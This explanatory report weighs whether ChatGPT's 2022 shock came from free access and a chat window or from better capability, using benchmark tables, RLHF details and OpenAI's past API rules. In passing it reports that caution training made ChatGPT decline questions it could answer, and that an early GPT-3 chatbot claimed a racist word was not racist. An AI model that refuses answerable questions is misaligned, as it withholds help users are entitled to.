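# Why ChatGPT shocked institutions: free public access versus a jump in capability

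## What was released in November 2022, and the argument about its effect

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that replies in ordinary language to whatever a person types. OpenAI put it online on 30 November 2022 and let anyone with a free account use it. The company expected a modest trial. Instead, many schools rushed to ban the program and Google treated it as a "code red" threat, according to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024). By September 2026 it had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by OpenAI's count, a figure that *ChatGPT a 4 ans* (Laurence, 2026) repeats for its fourth anniversary.

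OpenAI released GPT-3, an earlier model of the same family, in 2020, and finished training the model it built ChatGPT from in early 2022, but the alarm followed ChatGPT's release that November. One explanation is that free access, a chat window and the product's presentation caused the alarm, and that any gain in the model's capability mattered much less.

### The system and how OpenAI made it

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, which its makers tune on a huge body of text until the model is good at predicting the next word. GPT-3 has about 175 billion of these numbers and learned from much of the internet, all of Wikipedia and two large sets of books, as Jeremy Kahn reported in *The inside story of ChatGPT* (2023). After this training alone, a model simply continues whatever text it is given. A person who types a question may get an answer or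 more questions of the same sort, since a list of questions is also a plausible continuation. Kahn notes that OpenAI found it tricky to make GPT-3 produce exactly what a user wanted.

The usual remedy is fine-tuning, in which developers continue training the model on a smaller, chosen set of examples to change how it behaves without the cost of building a new one. For ChatGPT, OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of fine-tuning that pushes a model towards answers that human raters prefer. According to OpenAI's launch post (2022), human trainers first wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these with older examples, recast as dialogue, and fine-tuned a GPT-3.5 series model on the result. Trainers then ranked alternative replies to the same message, and OpenAI used the rankings to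 build a "reward model", a program that scores a reply by estimating how much a rater would like it. Finally, an algorithm adjusted the chatbot so that its replies scored higher. OpenAI repeated the process several times.

OpenAI had already used this method for InstructGPT, an earlier model that follows a single written instruction, and the launch post mentions only "slight differences" in how the company collected the data. The visible difference was that ChatGPT held a conversation, so a user could ask a follow-up question or tell the program that it had misunderstood.

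People outside OpenAI had used the earlier models mainly through an API (application programming interface), a paid channel through which developers send text to a model from their own software and get text back. ChatGPT was a web page with a text box, and it was free during the preview. It did not save past conversations, the first feature users asked for. OpenAI warned in its launch post that the program sometimes wrote plausible nonsense, was wordy, and might fail a question in one phrasing and answer it in another. Users who sent feedback could enter a contest for up to $500 in API credits.

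### What OpenAI expected

OpenAI came close to not releasing ChatGPT. According to Kahn, a team began work on the chatbot in early 2022 because conversation supplies constant human feedback, which made it a convenient way to train a better model. The first outside testers were lukewarm and unsure what to talk to it about. OpenAI turned to chatbots for particular professions, ran short of suitable data, and returned to the general one. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kahn that he had been among the doubters. In February 2023 he told Forbes that "none of us were that enamored by it," in an interview that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes on his blog.

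The Verge interviewed four members of the team two years later. About 50 friends and relatives of the staff tried a prototype, and one researcher recalled that roughly 10 percent of them used it every day. Some colleagues wanted to wait for GPT-4, a stronger model already in development. Others had just watched Meta withdraw Galactica, a science chatbot that had invented research. John Schulman, a co-founder, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, argued for releasing the chatbot at once, and Schulman settled the matter about two weeks before the launch. Rivalry may have influenced the decision, since The Verge also cites a New York Times report that some staff feared a competitor would launch first.

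Doubts about ChatGPT lasted until the night before its release. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, recalled on the company's podcast that the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, asked the model ten hard questions that night and found perhaps five of the answers acceptable (OpenAI, 2025).

Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic that OpenAI staff ran a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000. This is the best-known figure for the company's expectations, and Willison reproduces the passage. The account came from one employee, though the article drew on interviews with ten current and former staff, according to *The Saga at OpenAI*, Hendrix's 2023 interview with Hao. The Verge instead described a poll on the office messaging system Slack, in which most guesses fell between 10,000 and 50,000 and colleagues laughed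 off a suggestion of a million. The two accounts disagree about the top guess and may not describe the same bet. OpenAI announced a million users after five days, so in both accounts the typical guess was too low by a factor of ten or more. AI Impacts' *How popular is ChatGPT?* notes that the million-user figure seems to rest on one message from Altman. Brockman had expected no more than a single Twitter thread with 5,000 likes, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI's president had no idea ChatGPT would be such a hit* (2023). Altman said in January 2023 that he would have guessed about a tenth of the hype.

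The people who knew the models best saw no reason to expect the new one to cause a sensation, which fits the view that its abilities were familiar. But familiarity also makes insiders poor judges of how a model will seem to others. Chen said on the podcast that people who build models adapt to them so quickly that they can no longer see what a newcomer sees. The staff's surprise is therefore good evidence that OpenAI did not plan the shock, but rather weak evidence about how large the advance was. Most of these recollections also date from after ChatGPT's success, when a story of a humble launch had become part of the company's lore.

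### Terms that the dispute tends to blur

People who argue about ChatGPT often use "better" and "became available" to mean several things at once. This report uses five terms to distinguish these meanings.

*Capability* is what a model can do, as measured by tests, when a competent person prompts it. *Usability* is how much of that capability an untrained person can get without special effort. If an expert can get a decent sonnet from a model by giving it a page of careful examples, but a schoolchild who types "write me a sonnet" gets rubbish, the model has the capability but lacks usability. *Access* means who can use a model, at what price and after how many steps. *Framing* is how people name, describe and report on a release. For example, the staff had first called the product "Chat with GPT-3.5", and Altman introduced it to the public as an early demo. *Salience* is how much attention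 the public and decision-makers give to a matter, whether or not the facts have changed. A salience shock is a sudden rise in attention much larger than the change in the underlying facts.

The chat window improved both usability and access. People could correct the program in plain words, and they could reach the model in fewer steps. Training for dialogue also improved usability, in a different way, and most of the disagreement comes from this overlap.

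### The argument

Andrew Mayne, who hosts OpenAI's podcast and attended its meetings before the launch, said that GPT-3.5 had been out for months and that, on the company's tests, the new product looked like "the same thing" with an interface added and less need for careful prompting. *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT*, an online overview of the models, also attributes the popularity to the intuitive interface, since powerful models were already available. The full argument has three premises and two conclusions.

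1. Models of similar capability were already available before 30 November 2022.
2. The attention of institutions jumped at the launch and not before.
3. What changed at the launch was access, interface and framing.
4. So access, interface and framing, more than capability, caused the shock.
5. So small steps in capability do not guarantee small steps in public attention.

Premise 1 is true of the model family but less clearly true of its best models. Two days before ChatGPT, OpenAI gave developers a model called text-davinci-003. According to an analysis quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* (2022), this model had gone through full RLHF, whereas its predecessor had learned only from human demonstrations and highly rated samples. So developers had had GPT-3.5 models for months, but the version closest to ChatGPT for only a weekday or two, which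 is too short for the lack of alarm to show much. The premise therefore depends on the older versions having been similar enough to ChatGPT, which has to be measured.

Hao supports premise 2, telling Hendrix that policymakers were "barely thinking about" OpenAI's work before ChatGPT. By Altman's account, GPT-3 had taken about 24 months to gather a million sign-ups. But the public was already paying some attention to AI in the autumn of 2022. Programs that make pictures from written descriptions, such as Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's own DALL-E 2, had drawn a following, and OpenAI's chief technology officer appeared on *The Daily Show*, an American television comedy programme, five weeks before ChatGPT's launch. The premise is safest when limited to institutions and to programs that write.

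The first conclusion relies on the rule of thumb that a factor that hardly changed is a poor explanation for a sudden change. The rule can fail in two ways. First, a small change may cross a threshold. A model that is almost good enough for homework may need only a small improvement before millions of pupils want it. Second, the factors may depend on each other. A free chat window on a program that wrote gibberish would have interested nobody for long, so some level of capability was surely necessary, even if it had been reached months earlier. "More than capability" has to mean roughly that most of the shock would still have come if OpenAI had opened a slightly older model to the public in the same way, and that most of it would not have come if OpenAI had sold the new model only to developers.

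The second conclusion is easier to defend than the first because it needs only premises 1 and 2, the small step in capability and the large jump in attention. Someone who thinks a small improvement pushed the model past a threshold can reject the access explanation and still accept that small steps may cause large shocks. This matters for OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment, which is to release successive, somewhat stronger systems so that society can adapt gradually. The launch post called ChatGPT the latest instance of that policy, and Capital Brief's *OpenAI turned an accident into a $86 billion startup* describes the plan as a drip feed of public awareness that became a tsunami.

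### The rival view

The main rival explanation holds that the model itself had changed in an important way, and that the chat window only displayed the advance made by training for dialogue. In an example from OpenAI's launch post, InstructGPT was asked about Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015 and replied that he was very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus died in 1506, and then played along. *ChatGPT First Impressions*, an early post on the forum LessWrong, similarly found the program "evidently better than GPT-3" at following a user's intentions and the thread of a conversation. Both observations are weak evidence, because OpenAI chose its own samples and GPT-3 was by then an old model to compare against.

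Part of this disagreement is about what "capability" means. If a skilled person could have prompted the older models to give the same replies, dialogue training improved usability but not capability. If no prompt would have produced those replies, the training added capability, and premise 1 is doubtful. Tests in which experts prompt ChatGPT and an older model on the same tasks would show which is the case.

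Such tests would still leave open whether the training or the free chat window did more for the ordinary user. The ideal experiment would give one group of untrained people an older model in a free chat window, and another group the dialogue-trained model through the old developer channel. Nobody ran it in 2022, but other releases can serve as rough substitutes. Other companies had put free chatbots online before ChatGPT. If one of them matched it in price and convenience, was much worse at conversation and caused no stir, that would support the rival view. If one of them conversed about as well and still passed unnoticed, then access and good dialogue together were not enough, and framing or timing must explain more of ChatGPT's effect. Another useful comparison is between later releases that opened an existing model to everybody and those that gave a much stronger model to a few paying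 customers. If access was the main cause in 2022, attention should rise more sharply after the first kind of release than after the second.

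## How much better ChatGPT was than the models already available

The size of ChatGPT's advance depends on which earlier model it is compared with. It was much better than GPT-3 as OpenAI released it in 2020. But developers had been using improved versions of GPT-3 for much of 2022, and the argument that access caused the shock holds only if ChatGPT was close to the best of those.

### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

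OpenAI's model names give little idea of how the models are related. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reconstructed the lineage from the company's documentation. The table follows that account, except for the ChatGPT row, which follows OpenAI's launch post.

| Model | Release | Starting point | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
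| davinci | 2020 | (the original GPT-3) | none |
| text-davinci-001 | January 2022 | davinci | supervised fine-tuning |
| code-davinci-002 | 2022 | GPT-3 | ordinary text and billions of lines of program code |
| text-davinci-002 | 2022 | code-davinci-002 | supervised fine-tuning |
| text-davinci-003 | 28 November 2022 | text-davinci-002 | RLHF |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | a GPT-3.5 model from early 2022 | RLHF, with conversations |
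| gpt-3.5-turbo | March 2023 | text-davinci-003 | optimisation for chat, at a tenth of the price |

In supervised fine-tuning, developers show a model good answers and train it to imitate them, without the comparisons between replies that RLHF adds.

The base model also changed. OpenAI built the models it later called GPT-3.5 on code-davinci-002. According to AIwire (2022), OpenAI trained the series on text and code from before the last quarter of 2021 and had not previously announced GPT-3.5. So developers had been using a new generation of models for months before OpenAI gave it a new name.

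Sources use the name "InstructGPT" for different models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments on an InstructGPT built from GPT-3 with reinforcement learning. *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, MIT Technology Review, 2023) describes the InstructGPT that OpenAI released in January 2022 as a version of GPT-3.5. Ye and colleagues apply the name to both text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, neither of which was trained with reinforcement learning. The best-known experiments on "InstructGPT" therefore tested a fuller form of training than those two models received.

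### Results on standard tests

Ye and colleagues tested every model in the table except the original ChatGPT. They used 21 datasets covering nine kinds of language-understanding task, such as finding the names in a text or judging whether a film review is favourable. They ran the tests "zero-shot", with only an instruction in the prompt, and "few-shot", with one or three solved examples as well. These are some of the zero-shot scores, out of 100:

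| Test | Task | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | gpt-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI-m | Does one sentence follow from another? | 45.5 | 63.7 | 67.9 |
| QQP | Do two questions mean the same? | 69.5 | 81.2 | 77.1 |
| WSC273 | Whom or what does a pronoun refer to? | 59.7 | 61.4 | 66.6 |
| IMDB | Is a film review favourable? | 90.6 | 91.8 | 91.1 |
| SQuAD1.1 | Answer a question about a passage | 89.0 | 78.2 | 65.7 |

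The newer models improved a lot on MNLI-m, barely changed on IMDB and got much worse on SQuAD1.1. Ye and colleagues concluded that performance on these tasks had not improved steadily from one model to the next, and that RLHF made replies more human-like without directly improving performance.

Zero-shot scores reflect usability as well as capability, though, because a model may lose marks by misreading the instruction or answering in the wrong form. This partly explains the fall on SQuAD1.1. The test rewards a short phrase that overlaps with the reference answer, but gpt-3.5-turbo tended to reply in full sentences, often containing the right answer. Solved examples in the prompt show a model what form the answer should take. The next table averages over three wordings of each prompt, so its zero-shot figures differ somewhat from those above.

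| Test | text-davinci-002, no examples | text-davinci-002, three examples | gpt-3.5-turbo, no examples | gpt-3.5-turbo, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI-m | 52.6 | 70.3 | 69.0 | 69.0 |
| SNLI (same task as MNLI-m) | 47.4 | 72.4 | 62.6 | 68.2 |
| QQP | 63.0 | 80.3 | 79.2 | 80.7 |
| SQuAD1.1 | 78.6 | 82.7 | 55.3 | 80.7 |

On these four tests, adding three examples to the prompt removes most of the gap between the models, whichever was ahead. On MNLI-m, the older model goes from 16 points behind to level. This is the best evidence for premise 1, that models of similar capability were already available. A competent person could get roughly the same performance from text-davinci-002 as from the later chat model by including examples, but not by simply asking.

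The pattern has exceptions. When given three examples, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 82.6 on a Chinese test of labelling parts of speech, while text-davinci-002 scored 51.8. On ACE 2005, a test of finding names and other entities in English text, they scored 48.5 and 35.7. Some of the later gains were therefore real improvements in capability, at least with the prompts that Ye and colleagues tried.

The original GPT-3 was very sensitive to wording. On MRPC, a test of whether two sentences have the same meaning, removing the word "Answer" from the end of the prompt cut the share of replies that the researchers could interpret from 100 percent to zero. Three examples raised its score there from 32 to 68, so much of its weakness on that test was a matter of usability. On MNLI-m, however, examples raised its score only from 30 to 34, and guessing among the three possible answers would get about 33. Code-davinci-002,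 a newer base model, scored about 75 on the same test with three examples, before any training to follow instructions. The large gain in capability on this task therefore came with the new base model, months before ChatGPT. People who compared ChatGPT with the GPT-3 they remembered from 2020 were seeing both that gain and the effect of dialogue training.

These numbers are imprecise. OpenAI limited how fast the researchers could send requests, so they tested davinci and code-davinci-002 on 100 items per dataset, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 on up to 1,000, and the two newest models on whole datasets. For a score near 50, the sampling margin of error is about 10 points either way with 100 items and about 3 points with 1,000. Scores also depended on how the prompt was worded. The zero-shot averages for SQuAD1.1 had a spread of about 10 points across prompts, which is as large as some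 of the differences between models.

Gpt-3.5-turbo is also only a stand-in for the ChatGPT of November 2022, which may have done better or worse. Heaven reports that OpenAI updated the chatbot several times in its first three months, and Ye and colleagues suspected that gpt-3.5-turbo was a smaller model than text-davinci-003.

A more serious problem is that these tests cover little of what people wanted from ChatGPT. Ouyang and colleagues sorted the requests that customers sent to OpenAI's models and found that about 57 percent were for open-ended writing and brainstorming, while only about 18 percent were for classification and question answering. A model could become much better at writing letters or essays without any change in its score for recognising paraphrases.

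### What the builders said

In March 2023 MIT Technology Review published Heaven's interviews with four people who had worked on ChatGPT. John Schulman, who led its creation according to Patel's *John Schulman*, said that raw capabilities on standard benchmarks "don't actually differ substantially between the models", but that ChatGPT was more accessible and usable. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, called it "not a fundamentally more capable model" than its predecessors. But he considered it "amazing progress" that OpenAI had brought it closer to what people want, because it spoke in dialogue, tried to be helpful and was easy to reach in a chat interface.

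Leike also said that the same basic models had been on the API for "almost a year". They could not have been there any longer, since the underlying model dates only from early 2022.

Liam Fedus, a scientist on the project, said that the team had added some conversational data and adjusted the training a little, so it had not wanted to present the model as a fundamental advance. But he said the conversational data turned out to have "a big positive impact on ChatGPT". This gives some reason to doubt that the chat window explains the improvement, because conversational data changes the model itself. Some of the improvement would have remained even if OpenAI had offered the new model only through the old developer channel.

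The interviews are consistent with the test results, and a company usually has more reason to exaggerate a product's novelty than to play it down. But OpenAI also had a reason to stress continuity, because a familiar model was easier to defend releasing under the standards it had set for earlier ones. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, told Heaven that the team had not seen the model as a completely new risk because GPT-3.5 was already in use. Schulman's statement was also only about standard benchmarks, which, like the tests that Ye and colleagues ran, do not measure open-ended writing.

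### The case for a real advance

The best evidence that this kind of training makes a large difference comes from Ouyang and colleagues, who asked people which replies they preferred. They hired about 40 contractors after screening them for sensitivity to harmful text and to the preferences of different groups. The contractors wrote example answers for a first round of imitation training, which used about 13,000 prompts. For another 33,000 prompts, they ranked between four and nine replies.

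The researchers fitted the reward model's scores, written r, to these rankings so that the probability of a person preferring reply A to reply B was

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of winning, while a reply that scores 1 point higher than the other has about a 73 percent chance. The reinforcement learning that followed used about 31,000 prompts and included a penalty for drifting from the model trained by imitation.

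Contractors compared the models' replies to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred InstructGPT's replies to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size 85 percent of the time, give or take 3 points. They even preferred the replies of a small InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the full GPT-3, with 175 billion.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested GPT-3 with a prompt, an introductory text with examples, meant to make it follow instructions. Two of the researchers spent an hour each searching for one, and the team used the prompt that earned the highest score from the reward model. InstructGPT still won 71 percent of the time, give or take 4 points. The prompt therefore cut InstructGPT's lead over an even 50 percent from 35 points to 21. By this rough measure, careful prompting recovered two fifths of the advantage. Writing a separate prompt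 for each task might have recovered more, so the remaining 21 points may not all reflect capability.

The result held when the prompts or the judges changed. The test prompts came from users of early InstructGPT models, which could put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but prompts written for GPT-3 produced similar results. A separate group of contractors, who had supplied no training data, had much the same preferences. Still, most comparisons had only one judge, and the contractors agreed with each other only about 73 percent of the time.

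In one example, the researchers asked GPT-3 and InstructGPT, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more story assignments, while InstructGPT began the story. Anyone whose first experience of a language model was a reply like GPT-3's would have had little reason to continue.

This evidence gives the rival view only limited support because it compares InstructGPT with GPT-3. By November 2022 the relevant alternative was text-davinci-002, which had a stronger base model and had already learned to follow instructions by imitation. Ouyang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved on imitation alone, so people probably preferred ChatGPT's replies to those of text-davinci-002. But neither they nor Ye and colleagues asked people to compare these two models on open-ended requests. In such a comparison, ChatGPT's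 figure would probably have been lower than 85 percent because text-davinci-002 was better than GPT-3.

The most distinctive thing OpenAI added for ChatGPT was training for conversation. People could already chat with earlier models, and about 8 percent of the requests that Ouyang and colleagues sorted were chat. Leike told Heaven that raters judged ChatGPT partly on skills specific to an assistant, such as asking a question when a request was unclear. Schulman said that the model more readily inferred what users meant, and that they could get what they wanted by going back and forth with it.

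A modest model can become useful when the user can correct it. Suppose each reply has a 50 percent chance of satisfying the user, independent of earlier replies. With up to two corrections, the chance of getting a satisfactory reply is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent. The real gain would be smaller, because a model that gets a request wrong once may well get it wrong again. But even a small improvement in how a model handles corrections would add up over a conversation, and a test that scores single replies would not measure it.

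The evidence that ChatGPT invented fewer facts is thinner. In tasks where the prompt contained all the necessary information, such as summarising a text, Ouyang and colleagues found invented material in 21 percent of InstructGPT's replies and 41 percent of GPT-3's. This large improvement again came before ChatGPT. Schulman claimed only that ChatGPT itself seemed "a bit more factual and safe" than other models in limited checks before the launch. OpenAI's launch post said false answers were hard to remove because reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check replies against, and because training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could have answered correctly.

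ChatGPT may also have handled false assumptions better. Ouyang and colleagues had listed this as a weakness of InstructGPT. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT gave several theories before adding that there was no hard evidence for them. OpenAI advertised that ChatGPT could challenge incorrect premises, using the Columbus question as its example. The two cases suggest progress, but a couple of hand-picked conversations cannot show how often the newer model still accepted false premises.

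### Whether usability counts as capability

One reason to use separate words for ease of use and capability is that one can improve while the other gets worse. Ouyang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made a model's replies more popular but lowered its scores on some standard tests of reading and translation, a drop they called an "alignment tax". They reduced the drop by mixing in some of the original next-word training, but could not eliminate it.

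The reinforcement-learning stage for the largest InstructGPT used less than 2 percent of the computation that went into GPT-3. With so little extra training, it seems more likely that the model already had most of its skill at writing stories or explaining code, and that this stage made it use that skill when someone asked in plain words. The training also penalised the model for drifting away from the earlier model, which favoured replies that the earlier model might have given.

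However, "might have given anyway" should not include everything a model can be prompted to produce. A language model assigns at least a tiny probability to almost any text, and even a very weak model can produce an essay if the prompt contains the finished essay. Capability under competent prompting is a useful idea only if the prompter doesn't do the model's task for it. A prompt with three examples of judging whether one sentence follows from another mostly shows the model the form of the answer, and the model still has to make the judgement. A page-long prompt with an outline and sample paragraphs supplies a good part of the essay. The test results therefore show fairly well that text-davinci-002 had much of the later models' capability for narrow tasks, but leave more doubt about long pieces of writing.

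Ease of use is also arguably a capability in its own right. Working out what somebody wants from a vague request takes skill, and we would call a human assistant who could do it more capable than one who needed three worked examples. Reliability matters too. Ouyang and colleagues report that GPT-3 correctly answered one of their questions about a piece of code about half the time. A programmer can try several times and pick out the right answer, but a beginner who can't tell which answers are right gets much less from the same model. When an expert writes the prompts and selects among the replies, the results partly reflect the expert's own skill.

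If capability is defined narrowly, as what a competent person can get from a model, premise 1 holds reasonably well. The few-shot results and the builders support it, though there are exceptions on particular tests and it is uncertain for open-ended writing. Premise 1 is much weaker if capability means what an ordinary person gets by asking. With plain instructions, text-davinci-002 was well behind gpt-3.5-turbo on several tests, and text-davinci-003, the nearest equivalent to ChatGPT that developers had, was two days old when ChatGPT launched.

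Changing the definition exposes a gap in the argument, though it does not settle what caused the shock. Premise 3 lists access, interface and framing as the things that changed at the launch, but omits the training that made the model easier for beginners to use. Under the narrow definition, that training is not a gain in capability, but it is not a gain in access either. Anyone making the argument fairly has to add it to the list and then consider how much of the shock would have come without it.

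Developers reacted calmly to text-davinci-002 earlier in 2022. Those who already knew how to write prompts had the least to gain from a model that needed less prompting, so their reaction is a poor guide to how teachers or office workers would have responded to the same model in a free chat window.

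## What free access and a chat window changed

In mid-2022, people who could not program could already use a GPT-3.5 model through OpenAI's Playground, a web page where anyone with an account could type text and have the model continue it. ChatGPT took fewer steps to use and cost less, so the access explanation depends on how many people the Playground had put off.

### Getting an answer in mid-2022

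OpenAI had been widening access to its models for two years. It opened the API in June 2020 as a limited beta with a waiting list, according to AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021). OpenAI invited requests from people who wanted to add the models to a product, build a new application or explore the technology's limits, so the API held little appeal for someone who wanted help with a letter.

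The beta was free until October 2020, when users had to choose a plan. The Next Web's *OpenAI reveals the pricing plans for its API* lists a free trial of three months or 100,000 tokens, $100 a month for 2 million tokens, and $400 a month for 10 million. A token is a piece of a word the model handles as a unit, and 1,000 tokens make about 750 English words. OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list on 18 November 2021 and offered newcomers an improved Playground and dozens of example prompts. People in some countries, including Cuba, Iran and Russia, still could not sign up.

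By September 2022 OpenAI charged by the token. It gave new users $18 of credit to spend within three months and billed Playground use like any other API use (*Pricing*, 2022). On 1 September the price of its largest models fell from 6 cents to 2 cents per 1,000 tokens, as Angela (2022) announced on the company's forum in *The OpenAI API is now more affordable*. The cut covered text-davinci-002, the GPT-3.5 model that followed plain instructions, according to the copy of OpenAI's help articles in *openai dataset*.

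A non-programmer went through these steps before and after ChatGPT:

| Step | GPT-3.5 in the Playground, mid-2022 | ChatGPT, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Find it | A tool on a site for developers | A public chat page |
| Register | OpenAI account | OpenAI account |
| Pay | Trial credit, then a charge per token | Free during the preview |
| Set up | Choose a model and a maximum reply length | Nothing |
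| Ask | Write an instruction, or text for the model to continue | Type a message |
| Correct | Edit the text and run it again | Type another message |

ChatGPT mainly removed the need to pay and to write a careful prompt. Users still had to register, as Ars Technica's *OpenAI invites everyone to test new AI-powered chatbot* (2022) reported the day after the launch.

The price probably stopped few people from trying the Playground once. Even at 6 cents per 1,000 tokens, $18 bought 300,000 tokens, or about 225,000 words of prompts and replies. But a newcomer had to work out what a token was, and a pupil who wanted help every week would have had to start paying after three months. Nobody seems to have measured how many people gave up at each step.

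### What the dialogue format did

To hold a conversation in the Playground, a user had to write the beginning of a script. It might contain a sentence describing a helpful assistant, a label for each speaker and the first question, with the last line left blank for the model to fill in. The user also needed a "stop sequence", a string of characters that ends the reply, or the model might write the user's next line too. Text-davinci-002 could follow a plain instruction, so a single request no longer needed a script, but a conversation still did.

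ChatGPT's window handled this bookkeeping, which a competent programmer could have automated since 2020. Users could also ask for things more simply, but that was partly a result of the model's training.

The chat format also reduced what users had to know to fix a bad reply. In the Playground, they had to guess which part of the prompt had caused the problem, rewrite it and run it again. In ChatGPT, they could say what they disliked in a follow-up message, which most people can do, including many who wouldn't know how to reword the prompt.

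ChatGPT conversations were also easy to share. A screenshot shows which words came from the user and which from the program. Text from the API needed more explanation, and OpenAI, in its *Sharing & publication policy*, told people who published it to describe how they had divided the drafting and editing with the model. Anyone who doubted a screenshot could ask ChatGPT the same question for free, though the reply might differ. Screenshots were the obvious way to share conversations at first, since OpenAI didn't add shared links until May 2023, according to the timeline in *Inside OpenAI* (Gergely, 2023).

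### Why nobody had built it

No outside developer had become famous by adding a chat window before ChatGPT, which is odd if the window made so much difference. In the *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, from January 2023, Altman says that ChatGPT's model had been in the API for "10 months or something" before OpenAI made the chatbot, and that he had expected somebody else to build it. He says OpenAI had kept urging developers to try dialogue, but "people wouldn't quite do it".

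This is the simplest form of the access argument, and it comes from the head of the company. Ten months is roughly right for the model family, but the public got the dialogue-trained model before developers did, since developers could not buy it until March 2023, when Willison noted its arrival in the API.

A reader commenting on the transcript objected that OpenAI had long disallowed most interesting uses of chatbots. If that is right, developers had thought of the idea but lacked permission to pursue it.

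OpenAI's own terms support the objection. In September 2020 OpenAI required a review of every application before it went live, and one question was how open-ended it was. The terms called open-ended applications "especially susceptible to misuse" and described them as letting people generate large amounts of text from any prompt without friction, which fairly describes ChatGPT.

OpenAI's pre-launch review took developers some effort. In *Exploring GPT-3*, a handbook for developers, Tingiris (2021) warned that they could not know whether OpenAI would allow an application until it had reviewed it. On the request form, OpenAI asked for a link to the developer's LinkedIn profile, a video demonstration and growth plans (section *Completing the pre-launch review request*). The book's sample application answered questions only from a prepared file. Because it gave no open-ended responses, OpenAI's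 guidelines classed it as "Almost-always approvable".

Answers on OpenAI's developer forum were blunter. In *Is it allowed if I use the API*, somebody asked whether an open-ended conversational AI was allowed and was told no, because people might become attached to it, misuse it, or rely on it for medical or legal advice. In *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, someone answering for the company wrote that it limited chatbots to "a clear business or user-value purpose". The developer who started the thread complained that a rule change had ruled out an application halfway through development. Forum answers are weaker evidence than published terms, particularly when the person answering is unnamed, but here they agree with the terms.

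The best-documented case is Project December, a website where anyone could chat with GPT-3. Jason Rohrer, an independent game designer in California, built it in the summer of 2020 using a borrowed login for the model's beta. According to *The Jessica Simulation*, a San Francisco Chronicle story, an account cost $5, and users could design their own characters. One user, Joshua Barbeau, spent an hour writing the paragraph that the program used to imitate his dead fiancée.

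The site attracted little notice until the Chronicle told Barbeau's story in 2021. Rohrer then asked OpenAI for more capacity. Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021) reports that, days after the story ran, the company raised concerns that people were training bots to be racist or overtly sexual. OpenAI told Rohrer to restrict the service or close it, and its conditions included an automated monitoring tool. He refused, and in September 2021 OpenAI began cutting off his access.

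Rohrer's case supports the objection, but it also counts against a simple version of the access explanation. Project December put a chat window on GPT-3 and charged very little, yet it went almost unnoticed for about a year. It ran on the weaker 2020 model, and its best results depended on careful descriptions like the one Barbeau wrote. With that model, a chat window and a low price were evidently not enough to attract much attention.

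OpenAI did allow some conversational products. In *Are we allowed to create public-facing (custom trained) support chat bots*, Christiaan asked about a technical-support bot for a company's website, and the reply called it "a good use case". *Repetition and Defamiliarization in AI Dungeon and Project December* describes AI Dungeon, a game that used GPT-3 to write a story with the player. If OpenAI wanted conversation inside narrower products, that may explain how Altman could remember encouraging dialogue when the company discouraged general chatbots.

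OpenAI loosened its rules for developers shortly before it released ChatGPT. From 25 October 2022, developers no longer had to wait for approval if they complied with the policies, and from 9 November they no longer had to register their applications, according to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026). The changelog gives no date for when open-ended chatbots became acceptable. An outside developer therefore had at most 36 days before ChatGPT's release, rather than ten months, to launch one without first waiting for OpenAI's consent.

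Cost was a further obstacle, which Altman did not mention. OpenAI charged for the prompt as well as the reply, and a completion model knows only what is in the prompt, so a chatbot has to send the whole conversation again at every turn. If each message and its reply together take t tokens, turn k costs k × t tokens, and a conversation of n turns costs

t × n(n + 1) / 2.

At 300 tokens per turn, a developer would be billed for 16,500 tokens over ten turns, compared with 3,000 if each turn were billed only once. That comes to 99 cents at the summer's price of 6 cents per 1,000 tokens, or 33 cents after the September cut. Giving a million people one such conversation each would have cost a developer about $990,000 before the cut or $330,000 after it. Shortening the older messages would have reduced the bill, but offering a free general chatbot would still have cost an outsider far more than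 it cost OpenAI, which paid only its own computing costs.

So the objection largely holds, and low attention before November 2022 was partly a result of OpenAI's release policy. The public's earlier calm is poor evidence that people had seen these abilities and were unimpressed, since most had never been able to try a general chatbot that had them. This supports the access explanation, because OpenAI had kept something from the public. It also limits the claim that similar models were "already available", which was true only for developers and the minority who found the Playground.

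The restrictions had reasons, though, and these had to do with how the model behaved. In the forum thread about the guidelines, one developer describes privately testing a general-knowledge chatbot built on GPT-3, with no content filter switched on. It gave good suggestions for a trip to Hawaii and then said that it was not racist to use a racist word. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to reject inappropriate requests, and without that training it would probably have been more reluctant to open a general chatbot to everybody. In that sense, some of the new access resulted from the change in the model.

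### How many people used it

In March 2021, OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* reported that more than 300 applications were using the model through the API, tens of thousands of developers were building on the platform, and GPT‑3 was generating an average of 4.5 billion words a day. In November 2021, OpenAI still put the number of developers in the tens of thousands.

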